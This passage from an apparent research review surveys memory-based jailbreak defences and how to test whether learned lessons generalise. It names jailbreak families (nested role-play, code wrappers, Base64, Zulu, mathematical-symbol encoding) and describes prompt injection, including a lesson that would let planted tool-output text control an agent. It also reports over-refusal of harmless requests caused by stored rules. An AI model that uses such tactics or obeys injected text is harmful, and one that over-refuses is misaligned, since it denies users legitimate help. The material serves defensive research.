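A system can also refuse to store a lesson until the lesson has passed some tests. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, first measured how much harm untested lessons do. An agent wrote a lesson after each task, and the researchers compared its performance with and without that lesson on four groups of cases. The right-hand column gives equivalents for a lesson about the nested story:

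| Group | What it contains | Jailbreak equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Source replay | The original task and slight variations | The same story with a few words changed |
| Near transfer | Tasks with the same underlying pattern but different details | A newly written nested story about poison |
| Boundary contrast | Tasks that look similar but don't call for the lesson | The grandmother's story about baking bread |
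| Archived success | Tasks that the agent could already do | Ordinary requests that the model already answers well |

For each group, the effect of a lesson is

effect = average of (score with the lesson − score without it)

Many lessons helped on tasks similar to the original but did harm on the boundary cases. Broad lessons without clear conditions did more harm than specific ones, both on the boundary cases and on tasks the agent could already do. Keeping only the lessons that improved performance on the original task didn't solve the problem, and errors accumulated as the agent stored more of these lessons. The researchers repaired some harmful lessons by narrowing their scope.

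They turned these tests into a procedure called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution. The agent writes each lesson in a fixed form that specifies when it applies, what to do, what should happen as a result and how to check it. The program then tries the lesson out temporarily on 8 new cases where it should help, 16 chosen to expose overgeneralization and 16 that the agent already solves. With scores from 0 to 1, it stores the lesson only if

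average gain where it should help ≥ 0.03

share of the 16 counterexamples failed ≤ 0.05

average loss on solved cases ≤ 0.01

A lesson has to pass all 16 counterexamples, because even one failure is a failure rate of more than 6 percent. Even so, a lesson that fails 17 percent of such cases would pass all 16 about one time in twenty.

If a useful lesson fails in a way that a narrower condition could prevent, the program narrows the lesson once and tests it again. One lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned rescheduling. It gained 10.4 points on the target cases but failed 3 of the 16 counterexamples, which included requests to cancel an event or add a second one. The revised lesson applies only when exactly one event matches and the user explicitly asks to change its time. The gain fell to 7.6 points, and the failures disappeared. The program rejected outright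 a lesson to act on urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against what the user wanted. That lesson improved several of the target cases but would have let anyone who could plant text in the output control the agent.

In one run, Tang and colleagues tested 380 candidate lessons and stored 104. Another 101 helped enough on new cases but failed the other tests, so a system that looked only at usefulness would have stored them too. The comparisons with other memory systems involve different base models, which makes the experiments on parts of the procedure more informative:

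| Version | Stored lessons that later did harm | Success on AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| No counterexamples | 10.6% | 75.8% |
| Lessons as free text | 11.3% | 72.9% |
| A language model judges the results | 9.4% | 74.1% |

Leaving out the counterexamples tripled the share of harmful lessons but lowered the success rate by only 3 points. An operator who watched only the success rate might not notice the increase in harmful lessons. In a jailbreak memory, the harm from such lessons would include over-refusal.

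The version with a language model as judge is closest to a jailbreak defence, because a simple program can check whether a booking is in a database but can't check whether an answer is harmful. Testing also takes many attempts, at least 80 for each candidate lesson if 40 cases are run with and without it.

### False diagnoses that persist

Narrowing a lesson can fix one that is too broad, but not one based on a false diagnosis. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for false diagnoses in published logs of Reflexion agents that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They borrow the term confabulation from psychology, where it describes people who mistake something they made up for something they observed. In an agent, memory confabulation means that the model writes a false account of the task into its memory and keeps acting on it, even though it is given the correct task at the start of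 every attempt.

To detect memories that had stopped changing, they measured how often an agent repeated itself:

repetition rate = (notes after the first that nearly copy an earlier one) / (number of notes − 1)

Two notes count as near copies if they score at least 0.85 on a standard measure of text similarity that runs from 0 to 1. Dixit and colleagues call a memory frozen when the repetition rate is 0.5 or more. The agent wrote notes on 50 household tasks, and its memory was frozen on 16 of them. Those 16 tasks took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for the others. This doesn't prove that repetition caused the extra attempts, since a hard task gives the agent more chances to repeat itself.

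In one of the 16 tasks, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave. Across the 16 tasks, none of the 121 notes named the right object. This is suspicious because the agent eventually completed most of these tasks, which is hard to do while looking for the wrong object. The researchers may have matched some notes with the wrong task, but the notes would still be repetitive. Repetition also occurred in programming, where an agent wrote nine nearly identical notes about a search whose bounds didn't update, without identifying an input that made the program fail.

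A false note can persist because the agent still has it in its input when it writes the next one. If the agent follows the note and learns only that the attempt failed, that feedback doesn't contradict the note's diagnosis. The differences between tasks are consistent with this. Feedback was pass or fail on the online shopping and household tasks, and memories froze on 82 percent of the shopping tasks that needed notes and 32 percent of the household tasks. On programming problems, where tests identify the case that failed, memories froze on 17 percent.

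Erasing the agent's memory before every attempt helped with only 2 of the 16 household tasks. It completed both on the first try, after needing 7 and 8 attempts with its notes. It failed each of the other 14 ten times in a row, including several it had completed sooner with its notes, so the notes were not the main obstacle in most cases.

A better remedy was to have a program extract the failed actions from the record and give them to the model with the task description. The right object then appeared in 86 percent of the notes, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But accurate notes weren't enough for the agent to solve most of the tasks. It still solved only 3 of the 16, and GPT-4o mini, which named the right object in every note without this help, solved 2.

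These are old models, but GPT-5.4 also invented a rule when Zhang and colleagues let it learn from failed attempts. After 200 puzzles, two of its five lessons were about straightening letter-like shapes by moving one of their strokes, which no puzzle in the set involved. The researchers traced the idea to a line of code that recurred in its failed programs and erased the leftmost cell of a row, a mistake the model had apparently taken for part of the puzzle.

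After a jailbreak succeeds, the model usually gets the least informative kind of feedback, a verdict that its answer was harmful. If it writes a lesson that wrongly attributes the failure to the story format, it will start refusing requests for stories, and those refusals seldom produce evidence that a request was harmless. The agent that Liao and colleagues describe keeps avoiding a working service for the same reason. A lesson that wrongly permits something is easier to detect, because the next successful attack can expose it.

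### How many lessons a model can use

Even a store of good lessons can be too large for some models. Jayaram and colleagues had six models learn from their own attempts at AppWorld tasks and varied how many lessons went into the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved steadily with more lessons, solving 79.8 percent of the tasks with none, 85.7 percent with 47 and 89.3 percent with all 191. The weaker gpt-oss-120b solved 39.9 percent without lessons and 51.2 percent with all 199 of its own, but 55.4 percent with about 29, which were the lessons derived most often and a few from tasks similar to the new one.

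The difference between 29 and 199 lessons is seven tasks out of 168. The researchers treat differences of less than about five tasks as noise, and they picked the best set-up using the test tasks, so the advantage is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. A model's score without lessons doesn't predict how much it will gain from them. Gemma-4-31B started at 63.4 percent, well above gpt-oss-120b, and gained only 1.2 points from its full set of lessons. Each model wrote its own lessons, so some of the differences between models may come from the quality of the lessons rather than the model's ability to use them.

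If weaker models do need a short list of lessons, a small model that screens requests for a chatbot couldn't simply read them all for each request. The system would have to choose a few, and choosing the ones most similar to the request could leave out the lesson needed to recognize a disguised attack.

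## What experiments with lessons written from jailbreaks show

Hu and Hooi's defence files each lesson under a label for a method of attack, such as "roleplay-nested-persona", and looks lessons up by that label rather than by their similarity to the request. It starts with an empty memory and adds a lesson only after an attack gets through, so it is close to a direct application of the Reflexion loop to jailbreaks. The published results are very good, but they provide little evidence about how well the defence handles unfamiliar attacks.

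### From a successful attack to a stored rule

A single language model plays every part in the defence, with different instructions for each. It handles a request in four steps:

1. The model labels the request's wrapper. It can pick a label that is already in memory, "other" for an unfamiliar wrapper, or "benign" if it sees no wrapper.
2. The program fetches up to two rules with that label. If there are none, the model picks the rules whose method seems closest, and if that fails too, the program looks for shared keywords.
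3. The model reads the request and the rules, and chooses between a normal answer, a mild refusal and a strict one. A strict refusal opens with a fixed apology and leaves out all code, commands and practical details.
4. The model rates its own answer for harm. If the rating is high, it writes a new rule, which consists of a label, a description of the wrapper and an instruction to refuse.

The program discards near-duplicate rules and keeps at most four per label. Requests labelled "benign" skip the rules and can't lead to new ones. A harmful request disguised as an ordinary question could therefore succeed repeatedly without the model writing a rule, even if the model rated every answer as harmful.

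The defended model's own ratings determine what it learns, but a different model, GPT-4o mini, scores the answers for the published results. Although both use the same scoring instructions, GPT-4o mini may catch harmful answers that the defended model overlooks.

### Results on four attack families

The four families are nested stories, requests wrapped in code, requests that a program rewrites and places in a new scenario, and requests with scrambled characters. For each family, Hu and Hooi started with an empty memory and sent the attacks one after another. Early attacks that got through before the model had a suitable rule count against the defence. These are the judged success rates on Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

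| Defence | Nested stories | Code | Rewritten requests | Scrambled characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 57.0 | 27.0 | 30.4 |
| Fixed instruction to refuse harmful requests | 10.7 | 57.0 | 25.4 | 28.3 |
| Reflection on single cases | 6.7 | 45.5 | 20.1 | 28.3 |
| AutoDefense | 8.3 | 18.3 | 10.2 | 18.0 |
| AegisLLM | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Stored rules | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The model reflects on single cases by commenting on each answer, and the program adds the comments to later prompts. AutoDefense and AegisLLM each use several cooperating model instances and keep nothing between requests.

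If each stream contained all 520 requests, the 1.4 percent for code is about 7 successful attacks, compared with nearly 300 without a defence. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3 Flash, no family of attacks succeeded more than 3.1 percent of the time against the stored rules. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics fell by at most 2.3 points. The defence roughly triples the number of model calls and increases running time by 43 percent.

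AegisLLM's rates are almost as low, so the low rates alone don't prove that a memory is necessary. The change over time is better evidence that the rules have an effect. On Gemini 3 Flash, Hu and Hooi sent the attacks in batches of 20, and the success rate fell to nearly zero in all four families after the first batch. Without the defence, it stayed about the same. When they froze the memory so that failures produced no new rules, the same attacks kept succeeding.

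The gap between 45.5 and 1.4 percent on code is harder to interpret. The stored rules are more general than comments on single answers, but the two defences also differ in how they select lessons and in whether a lesson can force a refusal. It is also unclear what the comments contained, because the prompt that Hu and Hooi publish for the single-case baseline is identical to the fixed instruction in the row above it.

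Their experiments removing parts of the defence, run on the code family with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, suggest that forcing a refusal matters a great deal. The model often failed to refuse when they gave it every stored rule instead of only the matching ones, and it often complied when they gave it the matching rules merely as reminders. One matching rule per request protected the model as well as two. In this defence, a rule seems to work more like an entry on a list of banned methods than like advice.

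### The same template with a new topic

In the published example, the first attack is a request for nested science-fiction stories whose characters plan how to break into software. The model complies and writes a rule about nested personas. The rule stops a later attack, a request for stories whose characters plan to teach children to get and use guns. Apart from the harmful task, the two prompts are identical, including the number of characters and the villain they fight.

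The lesson can't have been about the topic, because a rule about breaking into software wouldn't have stopped a request about guns. But the result doesn't show whether the lesson was about the wording, the wrapper or the tactic. All three stayed the same, so a rule banning stories about this particular villain would have worked just as well.

The family of rewritten requests is a somewhat harder test because its wording varies more. The low rate there (1.1 percent) suggests that the rules don't depend on exact wording. But all the attacks in that stream came from one method, and the memory contained only rules learned from that method.

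No stream tested whether a rule written from one family of jailbreaks stops jailbreaks from another. The defence is designed on the assumption that an unfamiliar wrapper may succeed at first. The model labels such a wrapper "other" and writes a rule after giving a harmful answer. Hu and Hooi built a memory from all four families, but they used it to measure over-refusal.

The researchers also chose how abstract the lessons would be. They told the model to label a request's format or method, "not its topic", and to summarize attacks in the same terms. The experiments therefore show that even a small model can follow such instructions well enough to write a useful rule, but not that it would have found the right level of abstraction on its own. It's also unclear whether the wrapper is the right level, since a rule about nested personas doesn't cover a hypothetical scenario that uses the same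 tactic.

An attack that combines several wrappers would be more informative. Hu and Hooi state in their abstract and conclusion that the defence remains robust against an attack designed to avoid triggering the rules, but they give no success rate for it and don't explain how they built it. The figures would be useful because the defence assigns one label to each request, so a nested story that also contains encoded text would normally bring up rules for only one of the two. The strongest attack that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 was also a combination.

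### Why it helps to cover one family

A defence that blocks a whole family of jailbreaks after one succeeds is useful even if it never stops an unfamiliar template. Attackers reuse prompts that work, and if the model had no memory of past jailbreaks, a template that worked once would probably work again with other requests.

A memory also makes better use of an unreliable judge. Suppose the model recognizes a share d of its harmful answers. On average, it will have given

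1 / d

harmful answers by the time it recognizes one and writes a rule. If d is 0.3, that is about three. A defence without a memory that relied on the same judgement would miss 70 percent of the harmful answers for as long as the attacks continued. This calculation assumes that the rule then works every time, which is roughly what happened in the streams.

Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, tested a defence of the second kind. The model stops after every 32 tokens and estimates whether the text so far is harmful. If it is, the program goes back to the last point that seemed harmless and tries again. They used three of the same families on a version of the same model:

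| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-checks without memory: before → after | Stored rules: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nested stories | 88.7 → 0.6 | 14.6 → 3.5 |
| Code | 93.3 → 30.2 | 57.0 → 1.4 |
| Rewritten requests | 47.2 → 9.9 | 27.0 → 1.1 |

The two studies measured success differently, as their starting rates show, so only the relative changes are worth comparing. The self-checks did better on nested stories but much worse on code, where the attack still worked 61 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. Phan and colleagues explain that the method can catch only what the model recognizes as harmful, and they name the code attack as a weak point. A memory should help most there, because one recognized failure is enough. However, AegisLLM reduced the code attack's success rate to 4 percent without a memory, so better checking can also help.

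The protection lasts only while attackers keep using the same wrapper.

### Over-refusal from stored rules

Hu and Hooi measured over-refusal with XSTest, which includes 250 harmless questions with alarming words in them. With an empty memory, the defended Qwen2.5-7B refused 9 of these (3.6 percent), the same as the undefended model. With the rules from all four families in memory, it refused 24 (9.6 percent), although their abstract states that over-refusal does not increase as the memory grows.

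They attribute the over-refusal to the labelling step alone, which mistakes phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks, but the accumulated rules also contribute. A wrong label does no harm while the memory is empty, because there is no rule for it to trigger. Once there are rules, the same mistake can lead to a refusal. Better labels would help, and so would rules that specify which requests to allow. They measured over-refusal only with no rules and with all of them, so the results don't show whether it would level off or keep rising as the model met more families.

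The XSTest questions have no wrapper, so they are an easy case for a defence that sorts requests by wrapper. A harmless request inside a wrapper is harder. For example, the model could correctly label the grandmother's nested story about baking bread as a nested role-play, and whether it then refused would depend on how it read the word "harmful" in the rule. Hu and Hooi didn't test harmless requests in the attacks' wrappers, and their tests of general knowledge and mathematics don't show how the defence would treat such requests.

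Choi and colleagues designed their memory entries to reduce this problem by also specifying what to permit. Their defence writes each entry from an attack paired with a similar harmless request. When a new request arrives, an embedding search finds candidate entries, one model discards those that don't apply, and another then decides whether to block the request. On AgentHarm, a set of tasks for agents that use software tools, the defence refused 7 to 14 percent of the harmless tasks. Other defences with memories refused 28 to 53 percent, and defences without memories refused 73 to 85 percent. However, attackers won't supply the harmless request for each pair, so someone else has to.

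Their tests with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, may also miss the hardest harmless cases. One of the fixed safety models they compared refused 3.4 percent of the harmless prompts in the tests of all six kinds of attack, and the refusal rates of two others varied by only 0.3 percentage points. This suggests that the harmless prompts stayed the same while the wrappers around the harmful ones changed.

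### Remembering activations or whole prompts

A memory of past attacks doesn't need to contain lessons. Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, store the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, taken from the layer where attacks and harmless prompts differ most. For a new prompt, their program averages the most similar stored attacks and the most similar stored harmless prompts, and checks which average is closer to the new prompt. One GPT-4o mini agent then drafts a response using that result, and a second reviews the draft. The program stores the new prompt's activations with the final verdict.

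Leng and colleagues also ran each half of the system alone. These are the percentages of attacks caught with Llama 2 7B as the protected model:

| Attack | Stored activations only | GPT-4o mini agents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish found by computer search | 76 | 93 | 99 |
| Evolved role-play prompts | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Requests refined by another model | 72 | 57 | 76 |
| Requests split into innocent-looking parts | 55 | 75 | 65 |
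| Base64 | 0 | 88 | 60 |
| Translation into Zulu | 3 | 16 | 19 |

The stored activations detected no Base64 attacks and almost none in Zulu. Both failures look like mismatched generalization. If the protected model doesn't represent a request as harmful, its activations provide little evidence of an attack.

Adding the memory to the agents improved detection of four attacks and worsened detection of the other two. On average, the agents caught 71 percent of the attacks alone and 70 percent with the memory. The losses probably occurred because the agents receive the memory's verdict, so a wrong "harmless" can mislead them. Leng and colleagues report that the full system is about 85 percent accurate on attacks it has never seen. But GPT-4o mini examines every request, so this accuracy isn't evidence that the memory recognized the attacks.

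*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) stores both examples and general descriptions of attacks as text, which allows a comparison between the two. One collection contains actual jailbreak prompts, and another contains summaries of attack strategies that a model writes from research papers. The system first compares a request with the stored prompts and blocks close matches. A model then compares the remaining requests with the strategies. If an attack passes both checks but a later check catches the harmful answer, the system adds the attack to the stored prompts but doesn't write a general lesson from it.

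Chang and colleagues tested learning from failures without the outside material. The system caught 3 percent of attacks at the start and 80 percent after about 90 attacks. It caught nearly all attacks from fixed templates after a few examples. It did much worse on two methods in which a language model keeps refining the prompt, because those prompts vary more in meaning. Stored examples worked best on attacks that looked alike, as expected when the system searches by similarity.

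With both collections, the system caught 70 to 91 percent of the attacks from those two methods, depending on the target model. Chang and colleagues also had a model replace words with synonyms until the attacks no longer resembled the stored prompts. More of the reworded attacks got past the comparison with stored prompts, but the whole system caught at least as many as before. They suggest that the changes weakened patterns that the strategy check relies on. This is some of the better evidence that a general description still works on reworded attacks when an example doesn't. But the summaries come from published research on jailbreaks, and the test attacks are published methods, so the summaries probably covered some of them. A model that writes a lesson after being fooled doesn't have the inventor's explanation of the attack.

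The system wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of 1,000 harmless prompts, 100 of which were role-plays. That overall rate is low, but the rate for role-plays could be as high as 16 percent if all 16 flagged prompts were role-plays.

Learning from failures also depends on detecting them. In a separate test on attacks that had made one model give harmful answers, the check on requests missed 13.7 percent. The check on answers caught only 15.9 percent of the missed attacks, so the system would have learned nothing from the rest, about five in six.

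### Attacks from families the defence hasn't seen

Choi and colleagues come closest to testing whether written lessons carry over to another family of attacks. They used a memory built from one kind of attack against other kinds, and the defence kept 87 to 88 percent of its score. They classify attacks by strategy and argue, citing Dabas and colleagues on shared tactics, that new attacks mostly recombine old ones. But Qwen3-8B, the model that makes the final decision, can recognize many attacks without help, so we would need to compare the retained score with its score with an empty memory before crediting the lessons.

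In another test, the researchers left one kind of attack out of the memory, then let the defence keep learning while it faced that attack. Across six attacks on two benchmarks, learning improved the score in 11 of the 12 cases, by up to 13 points on HarmBench and 32 on AgentHarm. The defence can therefore learn from new attacks, but a gain of 32 points also means that the lessons from the other attacks had left a large gap in protection against the omitted one. Attempts to corrupt the memory changed the attack success rate by less than 1 point.

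*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record, from a commercial system that retrains a model instead of writing lessons. The security company Sangfor uses it to update a small model that screens requests. Staff confirm a new type of failure and supply at least 30 examples. If the failure is a new wrapper, a language model describes it as a set of rewriting rules, then applies them to ordinary harmful and harmless requests to generate about 4,000 training examples. Sangfor then retrains the screening model on these and the examples from earlier rounds.

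Ming and colleagues tested every version of the model on every threat, including those it had not yet trained on. Their measure is F1, which is high only if the model catches most harmful requests and most of its alarms are correct:

| Latest training added | Role-play | Requests in mathematical symbols |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new threats | 84.1 | 58.0 |
| Requests in classical Chinese | 86.8 | 57.4 |
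| Three new harmful topics | 87.3 | 66.6 |
| Role-play | 98.4 | 68.7 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 97.9 | 97.0 |

Training on one wrapper barely helped with another. The score on mathematical symbols didn't improve after training on classical Chinese and rose by only 2 points after training on role-play. It rose by 9 points over the three rounds about harmful topics, and then by 28 when the model trained on mathematical symbols. Training transferred well within a wrapper. After the last round, the score on a published attack that also uses mathematical symbols, but wasn't in the training, rose from 77 to 92.

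Ming and colleagues criticize defences based on stored rules because new forms of attack match none of the rules. Their results suggest that retraining has much the same limitation, though it seems to deal well with harmless requests that look suspicious. The original model flagged 67 percent of harmless role-plays, but after training on harmful and harmless examples it flagged under 2 percent and still caught 98 percent of the harmful ones. The process takes 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about 2 hours of human work. Over two months it handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training text because the models that generate the examples were too weak in that language.

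Two wrappers may be too few to learn from. Dabas and colleagues' model became more robust to unseen attacks after training on many combinations of tactics, which favours comparing many different attacks over learning each one separately, as in Hu and Hooi's streams. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained a screening model on attacks from a growing pool of strategies, and on harmless requests disguised in the same ways. It caught an average of 95 percent of harmful requests across nine benchmarks, more than any other screening model they compared. That average doesn't show how well it did on attack families missing from its training.

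### Explaining what would have gone wrong

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a lesson's content. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates that effect for a related problem, prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows it instead of the user's request.

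Wang and colleagues injected instructions into records of successful tasks and sampled what an agent would do next. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote a reflection for each step. It summarized the user's goal, pointed out the injected instruction, and compared the right action with the agent's proposed actions, including what each would have led to. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on these reflections together with the right actions. Unlike lessons an agent writes itself and keeps in memory, these reflections came from another model and were trained into the agent's weights.

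The useful part is what happened when they left something out. They trained three versions of Qwen3-8B on the same attacks and right actions, then trained a separate attacker against each version by reinforcement learning. These are the attackers' final success rates:

| What the agent trained on, besides the right actions | Final attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No reflection | 60% |
| The user's goal and the injected instruction | 65% |
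| The same, with a comparison of actions and their consequences | 17% |

Pointing out the attack was no better than leaving out the reflection. Nearly all the benefit came from explaining why the agent's own proposals were worse than the right action. Chi and colleagues found a similar difference between novices, who could describe a physics problem, and experts, who could also explain how to solve it. If the result applies to jailbreaks, a lesson that explains what a reader could do with the answer would work better than one that only names the attack as nested role-play.

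The attackers' success rates rose and fell during training, so the final figures depend partly on when training stopped. The version with the comparison also trained on more text. But I think a gap of more than 40 points is too large for these two factors alone to explain.

The agent also had to use the reflections when it chose its next step. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, the undefended Qwen3-8B followed injected instructions 17 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the fully trained version. When Wang and colleagues stopped the trained version from reasoning before it acted, the rate rose to 14 percent. Training also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it, from 61 to 52 percent, although a Llama model trained in the same way completed more tasks than before.

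Prompt injection is easier to explain than a jailbreak in one respect. The injected instruction comes from a web page or an email, so an agent can learn to check whether the user asked for the action. In a jailbreak, the user makes the harmful request, so it would pass that check.

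## How to test whether a lesson captures structure

Experiments on jailbreak lessons rarely vary an attack's surface and its structure separately, so the main question remains open. Holyoak and Koh varied them separately in a study of people, using four versions of the light-bulb story, and a similar design would work for lessons. Researchers first have to decide what counts as surface and what counts as structure. The design below treats the wrapper as surface and the tactic as structure. A lesson captures the structure if it still works when the wrapper changes and the tactic stays the same.

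### Four kinds of attack and a harmless look-alike

Suppose a model writes a lesson after the nested story about breaking into a network. Researchers then test it on new topics in five groups of prompts. The last three columns give the change to expect from a lesson tied to the wrapper, from a lesson about the tactic, and from a lesson that only makes the model more cautious:

| Shared with the original attack | Example | Tied to the wrapper | About the tactic | General caution |
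|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper and tactic | Nested story whose characters explain how to make a poison | Fewer attacks succeed | Fewer attacks succeed | Fewer attacks succeed |
| Wrapper only | Nested story about a bakery, plus an encoded request about poison | Fewer attacks succeed | No change | Fewer attacks succeed |
| Tactic only | Hypothetical scenario about poison | No change | Fewer attacks succeed | Fewer attacks succeed |
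| Neither | Encoded request about poison, with no story | No change | No change | Fewer attacks succeed |
| Wrapper, but no harm | Nested story in which a grandmother explains how to bake bread | More refusals | No change | More refusals |

Hu and Hooi tested new nested stories, which can't distinguish the three kinds of lesson. Hypothetical scenarios separate a lesson about the tactic from one tied to the wrapper, but a model that has merely become more cautious would also refuse more of them, so the test also needs attacks that share nothing with the original. Refusing the encoded request in the bakery story is right, but a lesson about instructions disguised as fiction gives the model no reason to refuse it. A large improvement there therefore suggests that the model is reacting to the story format.

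Choi and colleagues give an example of general caution that could be mistaken for transfer, although it came from training rather than from written lessons. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B as a screening model on five kinds of attack and tested it on a sixth, leaving out each of the six in turn. On average it let through only 0.9 percent of the harmful prompts, but it also refused 17.5 to 20.4 percent of the harmless prompts in the same tests. Its refusals of harmless questions rose from 16 to 52.5 percent on XSTest, and from 57 to 94 percent on a harder set of the same kind. Its score was also nearly the same whichever attack they left out, as you would expect from a model that refuses more of everything.

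### Building the prompts

All the groups of attacks should use the same harmful requests, so that differences between groups can't come from the topics. Chowdhury and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when asked directly, because only those can show whether a role-play overturns a refusal. They also wrote a harmless counterpart to each request by hand, asking for the same output format.

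The harmless look-alikes have to be close enough to harmful prompts to lead the model into a mistake, like the counterexamples that Tang and colleagues used to check a lesson's scope. Looser counterparts would make the test too easy. For example, Choi and colleagues had harmless prompts written for HarmBench, and three people who rated 100 of them from 1 to 5 on how harmful they looked gave an average of only 1.23.

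The attacks must also succeed fairly often without the lesson, or there is little to improve. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) set aside two well-known collections of harmful prompts because attacks using them succeeded against undefended models only 0.7 and 2.2 percent of the time.

Some wrappers work better than others, so the groups will start from different success rates. Holyoak and Koh avoided this problem by varying the story and giving everyone the same puzzle. Researchers could do the same by writing lessons from several attacks and testing every lesson on the same set of hypothetical scenarios.

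### What to compare the lesson with

A lower attack success rate can have several explanations besides a good lesson, and so can a disappointing one. Each comparison deals with one of them:

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| No lesson | The attacks would have failed anyway |
| A general safety reminder | Any mention of harm would have helped as much |
| The raw transcript of the original attack | Seeing the example was enough, and the lesson added nothing |
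| A lesson from an unrelated attack | Any text that reads like a jailbreak lesson would have helped as much |
| A lesson written by a person | The model's lesson failed because no written lesson could have worked |
| The lesson supplied directly | The lesson failed only because the program didn't retrieve it |

Comparing a result with the score without a lesson can change how it looks. Choi and colleagues tested a memory built from one kind of attack on that same kind and on others. On HarmBench, their screening model scored 92.8 out of 100 on the same kind of attack and 80.8 on the others. It scored about 60 without a memory, so the memory added about 32 points on the same kind and 20 on the others, and only about 63 percent of the benefit carried over. On AgentHarm, the model scored 79.0 on the same kind, 69.5 on the others, and 71.5 without a memory, so by this comparison lessons from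 a different attack did not help agents. The scores without a memory also include plain harmful requests, which are probably easier to catch, so these comparisons may somewhat understate the memory's benefit.

A general reminder can work surprisingly well. Bayoumi and colleagues reminded Llama 3.1 8B to decline harmful requests, which lowered attack success from 21.7 to 8.0 percent but raised refusals of the harmless XSTest questions from 8.0 to 22.8 percent. Choi and colleagues found that a similar reminder to Qwen3-8B lowered attack success from 92 to 39 percent on requests refined by another model, but success rose from 77 to 82 percent on a family of rewritten requests. Researchers therefore need to test the reminder on every group of prompts, and it should be about as long as the lesson.

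Choi and colleagues also compared raw examples with written entries. Their screening model missed 52.8 percent of attacks with no memory, 42.4 percent with stored prompts and their verdicts, and 15.5 percent with written entries that only described what to block. But the model refused 13.7 percent of harmless prompts with these entries, compared with 1.9 percent with the stored examples. That rate fell to 3.7 percent only after the entries also drew on harmless counterparts.

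The unrelated lesson should match the real one in length and tone, and mention harm about as often. An efficient way to do this is to write one lesson from the nested story and another from an encoded request, then try both on every group, so that each serves as the control for the other. If the lesson from the nested story stops more hypothetical scenarios than the lesson about encoding, its content must matter.

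A person who writes a lesson for comparison should see the original attack but not the test prompts. If the model resists attacks that use hypothetical scenarios when given that person's lesson, but not when given its own, the model wrote a poor lesson. If it resists them with neither lesson, the model may be unable to apply such a lesson, or the two attacks may have less in common than the researchers thought.

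Supplying the lesson directly is a weaker form of the hint in the tumour experiments, because the model still isn't told that the request is an attack. If a lesson works when supplied directly but fails when the program has to find it, the search needs improving, and rewriting the lesson's advice won't help.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each group has 200 prompts, and half of the attacks succeed without a lesson:

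| Measure | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Nested stories on new topics that succeed | 50% | 5% |
| Hypothetical scenarios that succeed | 50% | 42% |
| Harmless nested stories refused | 4% | 14% |

The lesson lowers attack success by 45 points on the original wrapper and by 8 points on the new one. It also raises refusals of the harmless look-alikes by 10 points. These results mostly fit a lesson tied to the wrapper, but the 8-point drop might mean that the lesson also captured a little of the tactic.

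They might also be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. If the researchers drew separate samples of n prompts for the two conditions, with success rates p₁ and p₂, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

= 1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50/200 + 0.42 × 0.58/200) ≈ 0.097

or about 10 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 2-point increase in attack success to an 18-point decrease. The same formula gives margins of about 8 points for the effect on nested stories and 5.5 points for the extra refusals, so both of those are clearly real.

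Using the same 200 prompts in both conditions can tighten the margin. Some prompts nearly always work and others nearly always fail, with or without the lesson, and comparing each prompt with itself removes this variation. Suppose 33 scenarios that succeeded without the lesson fail with it, 17 do the reverse, and the other 150 come out the same both times. The difference is still 16 prompts, or 8 points, but now

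margin = 1.96 × √(33 + 17 − (33 − 17)²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.068

The range is now about 1 to 15 points, which just excludes zero. Pairing helps less when more prompts change outcome. If the results with and without the lesson were unrelated, about 100 prompts would change outcome and the margin would be 10 points again.

Chance may explain why 17 attacks succeeded only with the lesson, because models don't answer the same prompt the same way every time. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with a new random seed, the totals stayed the same but about a quarter of the individual outcomes changed. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that, for nearly one attack prompt in five, the scores of ten answers to the same prompt ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

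Averaging several answers per prompt reduces this noise. In an example where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts, Miller calculates that two answers per prompt cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half. Running the condition without a lesson twice is also worthwhile. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar check by comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise.

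A larger test would be better. Researchers would need about 600 prompts per condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true 8-point effect with separate samples, or about 300 shared prompts if a quarter of them change outcome between conditions. They could compare all the conditions at once using the methods in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), which extends Miller's paired comparison to more than two models.

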